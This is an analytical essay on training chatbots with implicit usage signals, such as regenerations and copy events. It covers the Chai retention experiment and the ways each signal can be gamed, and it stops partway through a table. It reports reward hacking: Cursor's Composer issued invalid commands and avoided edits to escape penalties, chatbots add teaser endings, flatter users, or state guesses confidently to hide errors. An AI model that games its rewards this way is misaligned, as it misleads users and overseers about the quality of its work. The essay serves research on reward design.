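# Chatbot usage signals as rewards: what regenerations, copying, conversation length, follow-ups and return visits measure, and how each can be gamed

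## How a usage log becomes a reward

Chatbot usage signals are things people do when they use a chatbot, such as asking for a different answer, copying a paragraph, continuing the conversation or coming back another day. Companies log these actions and use them to infer whether users are satisfied. Some companies also train the chatbot on them, so that its answers lead to more of the actions the company wants and fewer of those it doesn't. Search engines and social media used clicks and viewing time in much the same way, but mostly to choose which existing pages or videos to show. A chatbot writes its own answers, so training on usage changes what it tells people and how.

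Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot on Tuesday evening to draft a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. She reads the draft and presses the button for a different answer to the same message, which is logged as a regeneration, or retry. She copies two paragraphs from the second draft (a copy event). That draft ends by saying that most tenants forget one clause that gets landlords to act, and she asks which clause (a follow-up). She sends six messages before closing the window, so the conversation length is six. On Thursday she opens the app again (a return visit).

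Several readings fit this log equally well. A product manager would like to read it as evidence of a weak first draft, a good second one, an absorbed user and a loyal customer. But the user may have liked the first draft and wanted another to compare it with. She may have pasted the two paragraphs into an email to ask a friend whether they were legally wrong. She sent the follow-up because the draft left the clause out, so a fuller letter would have made it unnecessary. The six messages can mean interest, or five attempts to repair the first answer. She may have come back on Thursday because the letter worked, or because it didn't.

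The remark about the forgotten clause is a teaser ending, a closing line that hints at more information to prompt another message. It increased both the follow-up count and the conversation length without helping her.

### Why companies want signals nobody meant to send

All five events are implicit signals. The user produces them while using the chatbot, not to rate it, and someone else later infers from them whether the user was satisfied. An explicit rating, such as a thumbs up or down, a star rating or a heart reaction, is a deliberate judgement of an answer.

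Explicit ratings are scarce. The companion app Chai asks for a star rating on only 5% of answers (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*), and users of Meta's assistant leave a heart on about 0.1% of messages (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Han and colleagues call the heart "implicit", but users who leave one are deliberately judging the answer. Users seldom praise answers in words either. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 82% carried no explicit feedback on the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% positive.

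Everyone who uses a chatbot produces usage events. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for wanting them: real users are the closest available match to the people the chatbot will serve next, and their behaviour costs nothing extra to collect, while hired annotators must be paid for every judgement. But usage events are harder to interpret than explicit ratings, because copying a reply doesn't show that the user formed an opinion of it, as a thumbs-down does.

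### From event to trained model

The first step is to label a particular answer based on the event, usually with 1 for good and 0 for bad. Pang and colleagues worked with 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, Meta's public social chatbot. In their simplest scheme, a chatbot message gets a 1 if the user replied to it and a 0 if the user left. In one of their schemes, Irvine and colleagues gave a 0 to every answer that a user regenerated and a 1 to the rest. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rougher method that searches the user's next message for keywords. "Redo" or "incorrect" counts as −1, and "thanks" or "continue" counts as up to +1. The score shrinks when the new message is not very similar to what came before.

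A small number of wrong labels can change how a model handles a whole class of requests. Peng and colleagues noticed that users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, which gives the correct refusal a bad label. They found and corrected about 572 such cases in a dataset of roughly 186,000, or about 0.3%. Without the correction, their smaller model's accuracy on test items where refusing was the right choice fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

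Missing labels can do as much damage as wrong ones. Cursor, which makes an AI programming assistant, trains its Composer model on customer behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor at first discarded every example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Invalid commands therefore never received a bad score, and Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, because part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, it increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures, and the second by changing the reward function after its monitoring showed the rate of edits falling.

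The company then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the label from the conversation so far and the answer. Its output is typically a probability, such as the chance that a user would reply to the answer. The company needs this model because the log covers only answers that users have seen, and training has to score new ones. An answer can score high without helping the user, either because the signal differs from the user's benefit or because the reward model predicts the signal wrongly.

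Both the signal and the reward model's score are reward proxies, measurable quantities that a system is trained or selected to increase in place of the benefit its makers want. Gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the proxy in a way that leaves that benefit unchanged or reduces it. Composer's broken commands were gaming in this sense, which doesn't imply that the model intended anything.

A company can use a reward model in two ways. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot drafts N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Pang and colleagues used N = 20. The chatbot itself stays the same, and selection has a limited effect because an answer that the chatbot would write once in ten thousand tries will appear in only about one in five hundred sets of twenty drafts. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot. The chatbot drafts answers, the reward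 model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The cycle then repeats with the altered model, so an answer that was once very rare can become the usual one.

To hold this in check, developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model. For an answer x the quantity that training maximises becomes

R(x) − β · log[ π(x) / π₀(x) ]

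where R is the reward model's score, π(x) is the probability that the new model gives to the answer, π₀(x) is the probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes an answer a hundred times as likely as before, the penalty for it is about 4.6β. Averaged over the new model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, hence the usual name, KL penalty. Han and colleagues applied one when they trained on heart reactions, in a hybrid that repeatedly drew four answers and trained the model on the best. The penalty measures how unusual an answer would have been for the original model. It has no access to whether the answer is any good.

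The last step is an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares what they do. Random assignment makes this much better evidence than an old log, because the two groups differ only in the chatbot they got. But the test only establishes the effect on whatever the company counts. Cursor reports that in its A/B test users kept 2.28% more of Composer's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. When such measures closely resemble the training reward, a gain mainly confirms that the training worked as intended. Cursor's whole loop takes about five hours, from recording customers' behaviour through updating the weights and running automated checks to releasing the next version.

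### Watching a signal, approving a release, training on it

The effect of a usage signal depends on what the company does with it. The mildest use is monitoring, where staff plot the regeneration rate on a dashboard and investigate when it jumps. Monitoring doesn't directly change any model, but it can still put a little pressure on staff to improve the numbers. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) point out in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* that even when a school pays no bonus for test results, its teachers may still feel pressure to drill for the test, because good results make them look talented and can lead to a raise. A product team whose reputation depends on a dashboard has a similar incentive.

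Using the signal to approve releases selects the candidate models with better numbers, and one of them may have got its numbers for a bad reason. Han and colleagues recommend their heart-predicting reward model for this job, alongside other checks, because its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the live heart rate across ten models. None of those ten was trained directly for hearts, so the figure applies to approving releases, not to training. Training on the signal puts the most pressure on it. Han and colleagues' training run took on the order of 10,000 update steps, and every step that involved the heart reward pushed the model further towards whatever raised the predicted heart rate.

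It also matters whether a company uses the same signal both to train a model and to approve its launch. In a May 2025 post about sycophancy (a chatbot's excessive flattery and agreement), OpenAI said that its pre-launch A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and that its 25 April update had used thumbs ratings as an additional training reward. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers found the updated model slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the A/B results were good. If the approval test measures something similar to what training rewarded, a model that games the signal will pass, and will score higher than one that doesn't.

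### Why a signal that tracked benefit can stop tracking it

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being useful as a measure once people make it a target. The economics of incentives explains, at least in outline, why this happens and how to tell the bad cases from the tolerable ones, which the law itself does not.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that when a job has several parts and only some are easy to measure, rewarding the measured parts draws attention away from the rest, and a flat wage can work better than any bonus. Its opening example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the test covers, and the paper's model shows that the opponents can be right.

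A small version of the model fits on a page, and Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets it out. A worker puts effort a₁ and a₂ into two activities. What the employer gains is y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ plus noise, and what the employer can measure is p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ plus other noise. Suppose the worker earns a bonus b for each unit of p, and effort costs him ½a₁² + ½a₂². He then does best with a₁ = g₁b and a₂ = g₂b. The fs, which describe what the employer actually wants, have dropped out of his choice altogether. The bonus that yields the largest joint gain is

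b* = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (|f| / |g|) · cos θ

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the two lists of numbers, read as arrows, and θ is the angle between them. If the arrows point the same way, the bonus buys what the employer wants. At a right angle the best bonus is zero. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, characterises performance measures by two quantities, distortion and risk, and Kaarbøe and Olsen follow him in using this angle as the measure of distortion.

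A chatbot in training draws no wages and has no effort to spare, but the core of the arithmetic carries over. Let S be the expected signal and V the user's benefit, both of them functions of the features of an answer. The gradient of S, written ∇S, lists how fast the signal rises with each feature. A small training step moves the features along that gradient by some small amount η, and the benefit changes by approximately

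ΔV ≈ η · (∇S · ∇V)

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The step helps the user if the sum is positive and harms her if it is negative, even though the signal improves.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose answers have just two features, completeness and teasing, and S is conversation length in arbitrary points. Users talk somewhat more to a chatbot that answers fully, and much more to one that hints at things it hasn't yet told them.

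| Feature | Effect on signal S, per unit | Effect on benefit V, per unit | Spread in the old log (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1 | +3 | 1.0 |
| Teasing | +2 | −2 | 0.1 |

The dot product is (1 × 3) + (2 × −2) = −1. A step with η = 0.1 adds 0.1 to completeness and 0.2 to teasing. The signal rises by 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 points, so the company sees longer conversations. The benefit changes by 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so users are slightly worse off.

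The last column of the table shows why an analyst would have seen no warning in the old log. The chatbot that produced it hardly ever teased, so nearly all the variation between its answers was in completeness, which increases both signal and benefit. If the two features vary independently and nothing else affects S or V, the correlation between S and V in that log is about 0.97. The analyst would correctly conclude that conversation length was an excellent measure of benefit for that chatbot. But correlation weights each feature by how much it varied in the past, and training can change a feature that had barely varied.

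A second reason correlation can mislead is that two measures may share a cause. Gibbons, drawing on an earlier version of Baker's paper, gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and its company's share price. Both rise and fall with the business cycle, so they correlate well, but a bonus based on this year's earnings leads managers to neglect the long run. Similarly, people with a free evening may both chat with a chatbot longer and enjoy it more, but it doesn't follow that they enjoy a chat more when the chatbot finds a way to prolong it.

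The example also assumes that training can shift both features equally easily. I expect completeness to be harder to shift, because a model can add a teasing last line to any answer but needs knowledge to make an answer complete. If completeness is twice as hard to shift, the same training step adds only 0.05 to it, and the loss of benefit grows from 0.1 to 0.25.

The KL penalty has the opposite effect, because it penalises shifting a feature more heavily if the original model seldom varied it, as with teasing in the example. With bell-shaped variation as in the table, the penalised optimum shifts each feature in proportion to its effect on S times its squared spread. That gives 1 part completeness to 0.02 parts teasing, so users gain. A strong correlation and a firm penalty together therefore offer some protection, as long as there is completeness left to add. Once answers are as full as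 anyone could use, adding more no longer lengthens the conversation, and only teasing does. If a company retrains every month and takes last month's model as the new "original", the penalty also resets every month, so small increases in teasing can add up to a large one.

Pang and colleagues measured a similar effect on real data. When they selected the BlenderBot answers predicted to be most likely to get a reply, the share of controversial answers rose from 17% to 24.5% and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Human judges liked the selected answers no better than the originals. Choosing among twenty drafts from an unchanged model, as they did, is light optimization by the standards of reinforcement learning.

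### Four questions for any signal

Nobody can write down the gradient of a user's benefit, so anyone studying a real signal has to estimate the angle indirectly. Answering four questions provides most of that estimate.

1. What else causes the event? The more causes it has besides a good or bad answer, the less one occurrence reveals, and the more routes there are to raising the count without helping anyone. Length is a stark case. In chat logs from people who had gone through delusional episodes with chatbots, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that a message expressing romantic interest predicted a remaining conversation more than twice as long.

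2. How directly can one answer produce the event? A single teasing line can bring about the next message. No single line can do much to bring someone back in a month. Directness makes a signal easy to learn from, and the same property makes it easy to game. Pang and colleagues could train a working predictor of whether the user would reply at all, but failed to train one for the number of messages still to come.

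3. How late does it arrive? A regeneration comes within seconds. Day-30 retention, the share of new users who are active 30 days after their first use, takes a month to measure, and Irvine and colleagues note that the same users have to stay with the same chatbot throughout. Delay makes training slow and noisy. It also gives a user time to find out whether the advice was any good, so a late signal can carry information that an instant one can't.

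4. Would the user notice the gaming? Jackson and colleagues argue that people with work to do are less forgiving than a benchmark, so that every attempted hack ends up as a bug report. That seems right for a broken command, which stops a programmer in the middle of a task. The tenant with the cold flat has nothing to report. She got her clause in the end, and she has no way of knowing that it would have fitted in the first letter.

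## Regenerated answers as a sign of dissatisfaction

A user who asks for a different answer to the same message has usually read the first one but not yet used it. A regeneration therefore reflects a first impression of a single answer, and it looks more like a complaint than any other usage event does. Irvine and colleagues treat it as one in the Chai study, assuming that an answer was neither satisfactory nor engaging if the user regenerated it, and that it was reasonable if the user didn't.

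Regenerations are also plentiful. In an undated blog post, Chai Research reports that users regenerated about 20% of answers when its app served over 70 million a day. That gave the company 14 million regenerations a day to learn from, twenty times the number of star ratings.

### Why people press the button

Users sometimes regenerate an answer because it is plainly faulty, such as when the text breaks off or a character forgets her own name. In these cases, regeneration does signal dissatisfaction, as is usually assumed.

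Treating regeneration as a sign of dissatisfaction is partly correct for two people who tried *ReSpark* (2025), a tool that drafts data reports, and explained why they regenerated. One knew only what he didn't want. The other disliked typing, so he regenerated until he got something acceptable. Both were dissatisfied, but someone with the same complaint who didn't mind typing would have sent a correction, and the log would show a follow-up instead of a regeneration. Differences in retry rate between users can therefore reflect how much they like typing.

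Other users regenerate answers they don't dislike. One poster on OpenAI's user forum, in *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, describes regenerating to get several variants to choose from. MiniMax, which runs the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, reports that regenerations cluster at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, where users want their own "perfect moment". The company concludes that a regeneration is not a pass/fail verdict. If that is right, a user may regenerate four good confessions because the scene matters to her, and a system that counts regenerations as dissatisfaction will give the most absorbing scenes the lowest scores.

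Users can sometimes say how they want a regenerated answer to differ. Dartmouth's help page *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* describes an icon that offers "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise". A company that records only the click, and not the option chosen, will mix people who found the answer too short with people who found it too long.

Users also regenerate after technical failures, for reasons unrelated to the text. In *Extend*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports regularly regenerating because of server problems and then being asked whether the new response was better or worse, when the old one had been an error message. *Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion* describes the same experience after network errors and warns that these ratings would bias any model trained on them. Both posts are customers' accounts, and neither customer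 knew what OpenAI did with the ratings.

Refusals are another likely cause of regenerations. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a user who is refused can regenerate the answer and hope the chatbot complies this time. Sometimes the user is right to try again, because the refusal was a mistake.

Reformulated requests, like regenerations, can have more than one cause. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026), a production study, finds that people reformulate their requests more often in a creative assistant than in an ordinary search gallery (44.4% against 33.1%). Most of the reformulations in the assistant were requests to alter something it had made, such as "make it bluer", while gallery users reformulated because the results were irrelevant. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean that the assistant was worse at finding things, and the study counts the two behaviours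 separately. Regenerations are harder to separate, because a user who presses a plain retry button doesn't write anything.

Han and colleagues advise choosing signals that are abundant, correlate with long-term satisfaction and have an unambiguous sentiment. Regeneration is easily abundant enough, but its sentiment is ambiguous.

### What it means when nobody presses it

Irvine and colleagues write G(r) = 1 for an answer r that the user regenerated at least once and G(r) = 0 for any other, so their retry label is

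y = 1 − G(r)

A reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that a user will not regenerate an answer. The retry rate is the average of G over all answers.

In this scheme, the user has to do something for an answer to get a 0, while a 1 is the default. A 1 can therefore mean that the user was pleased, put up with a poor answer, typed a correction or closed the app in annoyance. It can also mean that the user rewrote the answer. Chai Research says that users edited about 3% of answers, and that an edit typically means the user is very frustrated after several retries.

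Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of answers are poor, and that users regenerate half of the poor ones and one in fourteen of the good ones. The retry rate is then 15% + 5% = 20%, the same as Chai's. Three quarters of the 0s belong to poor answers, so the 0s are fairly reliable. But the other half of the poor answers, 15% of all answers, are marked 1, the same as good answers that users kept.

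Research on written feedback also suggests that a lack of feedback reveals little about whether users are satisfied. *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (2024) extracted some 170,000 pieces of feedback from a million conversations, so more than four in five conversations contained none that the method could find. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) found that users' next messages reveal their self-reported dissatisfaction only to some extent. If users who report dissatisfaction often don't show it in their next message, the lack of a click on "regenerate" is even weaker evidence of satisfaction.

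This imbalance is one reason developers concentrate on signs of dissatisfaction. *DRIFT* (2025), a method for training on users' dissatisfaction, cites a dataset of real conversations in which signs of dissatisfaction outnumber signs of satisfaction by 12% to 5%. Similarly, Chai Research decided that no single measure defines an engaging answer, and looked for what makes an answer bad.

Charging for retries also changes what it means when a user doesn't retry. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Character.AI, a role-play service, is capping regenerations (which it calls swipes) for free users, who can continue by spending an in-app currency. Paying subscribers have no limit. The company attributes the caps to infrastructure costs. Free users who have reached the cap must spend currency to reject an answer, so the next poor answer is likely to get a 1. The retry rate would fall even if the model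 stayed the same.

### Kept answers and replaced answers

A regeneration also leaves behind two answers to the same message, and a company can use them as a preference pair, with the kept answer as the winner and the replaced answer as the loser. The reward model then gives each answer a score r, and training minimises

loss = −log σ( r(kept) − r(replaced) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The loss shrinks as the kept answer's score rises above the rejected answer's. If a user regenerates twice and keeps the third answer, we get two pairs with the same winner, but no information about which of the two rejected answers was worse.

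Pairs of answers avoid a problem with 0/1 labels. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes the training of Meta's social chatbots, reports that models trained to predict users' reactions could take a shortcut. The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could score well by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the answer. Regeneration labels would create the same shortcut if MiniMax is right about confessions. Both answers in a pair follow the same conversation, so recognising a love scene doesn't help the model tell them apart.

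Pairs of kept and discarded answers don't show why the user stopped regenerating. The ReSpark participant who regenerated until he was satisfied did prefer his last answer, but a user who gives up after the fourth attempt leaves an identical log. An interface that lets her return to an earlier version and continue from there helps, because she can then choose which answer to keep. A forum poster who liked to compare variants complained that earlier versions had started to vanish after each regeneration. When that happens, the last answer is kept by default, and a pair built from it may not reflect a preference. If the first answer was an error message, the pair only trains the model to prefer an answer over no answer.

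The way a company produces the replacement can also bias the pairs. In AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, the software ranks several answers, shows the best, and often stores the others as potential retries, according to Latitude's *How are AI responses generated?* (2023). When a player regenerates and keeps a stored answer, the preferred answer in that pair is always one the software ranked lower, because a player who likes the top-ranked answer doesn't regenerate and creates no pair. A new reward model trained only on these pairs could fit them perfectly by reversing the old ranking, including the parts that were right. Generating a new answer for each retry would avoid this.

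Latitude has said it wants to publish such data, and its *Playing AI Dungeon* describes a planned research dataset centred on players' edits and their use of the retry button. MiniMax already trains on regeneration patterns and on how long people stay. It first corrects the signals for systematic differences between groups of people and discards those that fall below a minimum standard of quality, but it publishes no figures on how much the regenerations contribute. Nie and colleagues mention that Meta's users regenerate answers, but regeneration is not among the five signals they list as having tried: continuing the conversation, love reactions, thumbs up, thumbs down and written feedback.

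### The Chai experiment

The 2023 study by Irvine and colleagues published figures for a chatbot that is now several generations old. The chatbot used GPT-J 6B, an open model with six billion parameters, which the company had fine-tuned on novels and other literature because standard dialogue data made it bland. The training log held 50 million partial conversations. Each ended with an answer from the chatbot, and the log recorded how many user messages followed, whether the user regenerated the answer, and its star rating if it had one. The company used best-of-N selection with four drafts. A small reward model, in most tests a version of GPT-2, scored the drafts.

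The study compared the retry label with two others. Let a conversation have N exchanges, and let i be the position of an answer in it. The continuation label is

yᵢ = 1 if N − i ≥ K, and 0 otherwise

so an answer counts as good if the user sent at least K more messages. With K = 1 only the last answer of each conversation gets a 0. (The formula printed in the preprint puts one answer in both groups, but its wording makes the intention clear.) The star label is 1 if the user gave the answer at least S stars out of four, and 0 otherwise.

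In the short tests, the company randomly assigned users to a version with or without the reward model and tracked them for about twelve hours, or longer if there were fewer than 20,000 sessions. With 12 million training examples, a reward model trained on continuation labels raised mean conversation length by 50.9%. One trained on retry labels raised it by 20.6%, up from 8.6% with 1.5 million examples. Irvine and colleagues don't find the gap between the two labels surprising, because the continuation label is close to a definition of what they were measuring.

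Conversation lengths on Chai vary so much, with one in a thousand conversations running past 5,000 messages, that an ordinary average would be unstable. The preprint therefore calculates mean conversation length only from conversations of at most 100 messages. If a change to the chatbot lengthens a conversation from 90 messages to 150, that conversation is left out of the average.

The more informative test followed separate groups of new users for 30 days, one for each kind of reward model and one without a reward model. The figures are changes relative to that last group.

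| Label the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

Retry labels hardly lengthened conversations, but they raised retention about twice as much as continuation labels did. If that result holds up, a company that used conversation length as a quick substitute for retention, as Chai did, would have wrongly chosen continuation labels.

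Retry labels probably beat continuation labels on retention in this test. The gap between them is 24.7 − 12.1 = 12.6 points. The preprint doesn't define its ± figures, but they look like standard errors. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(4.4² + 4.5²) ≈ 6.3 points, and the gap would be about two standard errors wide, roughly the conventional minimum for taking a result seriously. But the errors aren't independent, because both groups are compared with the same baseline, and chance variation in the baseline moves both figures in the same direction. If half of the variance comes from the baseline, the standard error of the gap falls to about 4.5 points and the gap is 2.8 standard errors wide.

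The advantage of the combined label over retries alone is another matter. It amounts to 5.6 points, which is 0.9 standard errors on the first calculation and 1.2 on the second. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The company reported the joint target as its best, and it may be, but the experiment gives little reason to think that predicting continuation added anything to predicting retries. (Whether to combine signals in general is a question for a later section.)

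The table also doesn't explain why retry labels worked. If they kept users by filtering out irritating answers, the retry rate should have fallen most in the group whose reward model predicted retries. It fell there by 7.9%, slightly less than in the other two groups, though the preprint gives no margins of error, so the three falls may be the same. If the starting rate was near the 20% in the company's blog post, a drop of 7.9% means about 1.6 fewer regenerations per hundred answers, or one fewer for every six conversations of typical length. So small a change seems unlikely to raise retention by a quarter.

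Perhaps the retry labels captured some broader quality that use of the button only partly reflects. Or the better model may have kept enthusiasts who would otherwise have left and who still regenerate their favourite scenes. A retry rate averaged over all remaining users would then understate the improvement for any one person. The published table isn't detailed enough to distinguish these explanations, though Chai could do so with its own data.

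Star ratings gave a similar result. Users gave four stars to 84.3% of the answers they rated and one star to only 1.6%. A reward model trained to predict at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and one trained on at least three stars by 9.8%, with errors of about 2.5 points. Training on four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Irvine and colleagues infer that avoiding bad answers matters more than finding excellent ones. That fits the retry result, as well as the suspicion that people give four stars without much thought.

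These measures also depend on things other than the text. Adding one second of delay cut mean conversation length by 3.0%, and two seconds cut it by 6.1%. Choosing among eight drafts lengthened conversations by 6.9% compared with four, and choosing among sixteen by 13.6%, but each doubling of the drafts doubled the computation required, so the company stayed with four. Multiplying the reward model's training data by ten added about 11 points to the gain in length, while multiplying its size by ten added 5. The reward model lengthened conversations roughly as much on Pygmalion, a differently tuned version of GPT-J, as on Chai's own model.

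These results come from a company preprint that was not fully edited. It still contains the placeholders "a further X% improvement" and "± X%", along with a note to add a line explaining a result. According to the abstract, a gain of up to 70% in conversation length "translates to" a gain of more than 30% in retention. But in the retention test, the group with the 30.3% gain had conversations only 16.8% longer. The random assignment and large groups still make the main comparison useful, but it is one experiment on one app, and an independent team would need to repeat it before anyone could rely on the size of the effect.

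The outcome it measures is also retention, which shows that people came back but not whether they benefited. Chai's chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. If someone wants entertainment, returning is reasonable evidence that they enjoyed the chat, but a lonely person's return could equally be a sign of dependence (see the section on return visits).

### Lowering the retry rate without helping the user

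Retry labels are safer than continuation labels in one respect. They don't reward a chatbot for provoking another message, so they don't directly favour the controversial answers that Pang and colleagues found when they selected for replies. A chatbot can still lower its retry rate in several ways that don't help the user. Most of these are inferred from how the label works, and the Chai study was too weak a test to confirm or exclude them because it involved only light selection among four drafts.

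A chatbot can lower its regeneration rate by giving blander answers, even if users like them less on average. Suppose users score answers on a scale where the average is 0, and regenerate anything below −1. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, users will regenerate 16% of answers. If the chatbot then becomes blander, so that the average drops to −0.3 and the standard deviation to 0.5, the rate falls to 8%, even though users have lost nearly all the answers they would have loved. Because the label records only whether an answer was regenerated, the chatbot gets the same credit for a passable joke as for a brilliant one.

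The nearest documented evidence comes from MiniMax, which names loss of diversity as the main risk in its own training on user behaviour. It stops a training run early when diversity drops, and says that models often overfit by their second pass through the data. But MiniMax trains on several signals at once, so the loss can't be attributed to regenerations in particular. Two findings also suggest that training on regenerations doesn't make answers much duller. When Chai used retry labels to choose answers, its users came back more often, which would be unlikely if the answers had become much duller. And at the turning points that MiniMax describes, users have very high standards, so bland answers would be the first they rejected.

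A chatbot can also prevent regenerations by putting several variants into one answer. If users who ask for a company name often regenerate to see more names, an answer with ten names will get fewer retries than an answer with one. Those users may want the longer list. But a tenant who asks for a letter to her landlord would have to scroll through three drafts to find the one she needs, and training on the retry rate alone doesn't penalize the extra reading. This link between retry rates and wordier answers is also an inference.

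There is better support for the idea that training on regenerations would make a chatbot comply when it should refuse. Peng and colleagues traced this harm to written complaints about correct refusals, and it ought to arise with the retry button too, since pressing a button is an even easier way to object. Preference pairs could make it worse. Suppose a chatbot refuses a dangerous request nine times out of ten, independently each time. A user willing to see ten drafts has a 65% chance of getting at least one that complies. If he stops there, the log contains a pair for every earlier refusal, each with the dangerous answer marked as preferred.

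Deleting all refusals from the data would discard useful complaints, because chatbots also refuse harmless requests, and a user who regenerates one of those refusals is correctly signaling a bad answer. Nie and colleagues report that false refusals on Meta's social chatbots once exceeded 20% on a test set drawn from users' conversations, and later fell below 5%. A person or another model has to judge which refusals were right before the retry label is useful.

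Hidden errors are the most troubling possibility, because users can't complain about what they don't notice. Leaving other causes aside, the chance that an error leads to a regeneration is

e × d × p

where e is the probability that the answer contains an error, d the probability that the user notices it, and p the probability that she regenerates once she has noticed. A chatbot can halve this number by making half as many errors. It can also halve it by making errors that are half as easy to notice, for example by stating a guess in the same assured tone as a fact and leaving out the working that would give it away. The label is identical in both cases.

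This can put honest answers at a disadvantage. Suppose the tenant asks how many days her landlord has to repair the boiler, the chatbot doesn't know, and 40% of users regenerate an answer that admits this. If the chatbot guesses instead, it is wrong 60% of the time, and users notice and regenerate a quarter of the wrong guesses. That is only 15% of all guesses (0.6 × 0.25), so training favours guessing, even though 45% of users who get a guess leave believing a wrong deadline. These numbers are invented, but training would still favour guessing as long as users notice admitted ignorance more easily than errors.

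The Chai study has no bearing on this, because role-play offers few facts to get wrong and the company didn't check any. Composer's clarifying questions are a related case, though Composer used them to avoid the penalty for risky edits, not to hide mistakes. How easily errors stay hidden depends on the subject. A programmer whose code crashes can send the answer back within a minute, so d is high and the chatbot gains little by sounding sure. The value of d is lowest for people who ask because they can't judge the answer themselves, and these people most need the answer to be right.

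## Copied, accepted and kept text as a sign of usefulness

People usually copy text from an answer because they want to use it somewhere else. The tenant who copied two paragraphs of her letter may well have sent them to her landlord, whereas a follow-up can mean that the answer failed just as easily as that it helped. Copying can also be a more precise signal than regeneration, because a company that logs the selected text knows which paragraphs the user wanted. It is also harder to provoke than a follow-up, since a teasing last line can prompt a reply but gives users no reason to copy anything.

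### What copying leaves out

Some of the most useful answers contain nothing the user needs to copy. If the tenant asks whether she can stop paying rent until the boiler works, and the chatbot explains that she could be evicted, she will probably keep paying and close the window. The log then has no copy event, even though the answer may have prevented her eviction.

Even programmers, who have more use for ready-made text than most people, often want an explanation instead. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, programs that read, write and run code on a user's behalf. The most common specific request, at 18% of prompts, was to understand existing code or behaviour. In a quarter of the sessions, the developers themselves wrote all the code they committed (saved to the project's history).

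People also copy text they don't trust. They paste it into a search engine, ask another chatbot to check it, or send it to a friend for a laugh. The company can't distinguish these copies from real use, because it logs the copying but not what happens to the text afterward. It also misses people who retype a short phrase or take a screenshot.

Users will copy a plausible error as readily as a correct answer, because they copy text before testing it. Copy labels therefore reward hidden errors, which retry labels only fail to penalize.

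A chatbot trained for copies would probably learn to write documents when users want answers. A tenant who asks about withholding rent might get a letter announcing that she is withholding it. If the company counts copy events, the chatbot can increase its reward by splitting the letter into four boxes, each with its own copy button. If the company measures the share of the answer that users copy, the chatbot can increase its reward by leaving out whatever people don't paste, such as warnings, sources and reasons.

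All of this is inference, because companies have published very little about copying in general-purpose chatbots. None appears to have described training one on copy events, and copying isn't among the five signals that Nie and colleagues say they tried at Meta. The closest work on ordinary chat, *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), used people's mouse and eye movements to predict which of two answers they preferred. These movements carried much more weight in the prediction than answer length, which is often the most important feature in standard reward models. So people's behaviour while reading contains information about their preferences, but it can't show whether they later used the text.

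### From copying to keeping

Coding assistants provide better evidence, because the programmer often uses the text inside the product that generated it. The company can record whether she copied code from a chat answer or accepted an autocomplete suggestion, which the tool displays in grey at the cursor and inserts when she presses Tab. It can also check whether the text is still there later, after she has had time to run the code and see if it works.

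*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether copying and acceptance track productivity. The 243 participants, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to solve as many coding tasks as they could with either no assistant, autocomplete or a chat window. The assistants used models that are now several generations old. Participants accepted about 11% of the 5,204 autocomplete suggestions they saw and copied code from about 36% of the 1,055 chat answers.

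| Model | Time per task, compared with no assistant | Suggestions accepted | Chat answers copied | Rated helpfulness (out of 10) |
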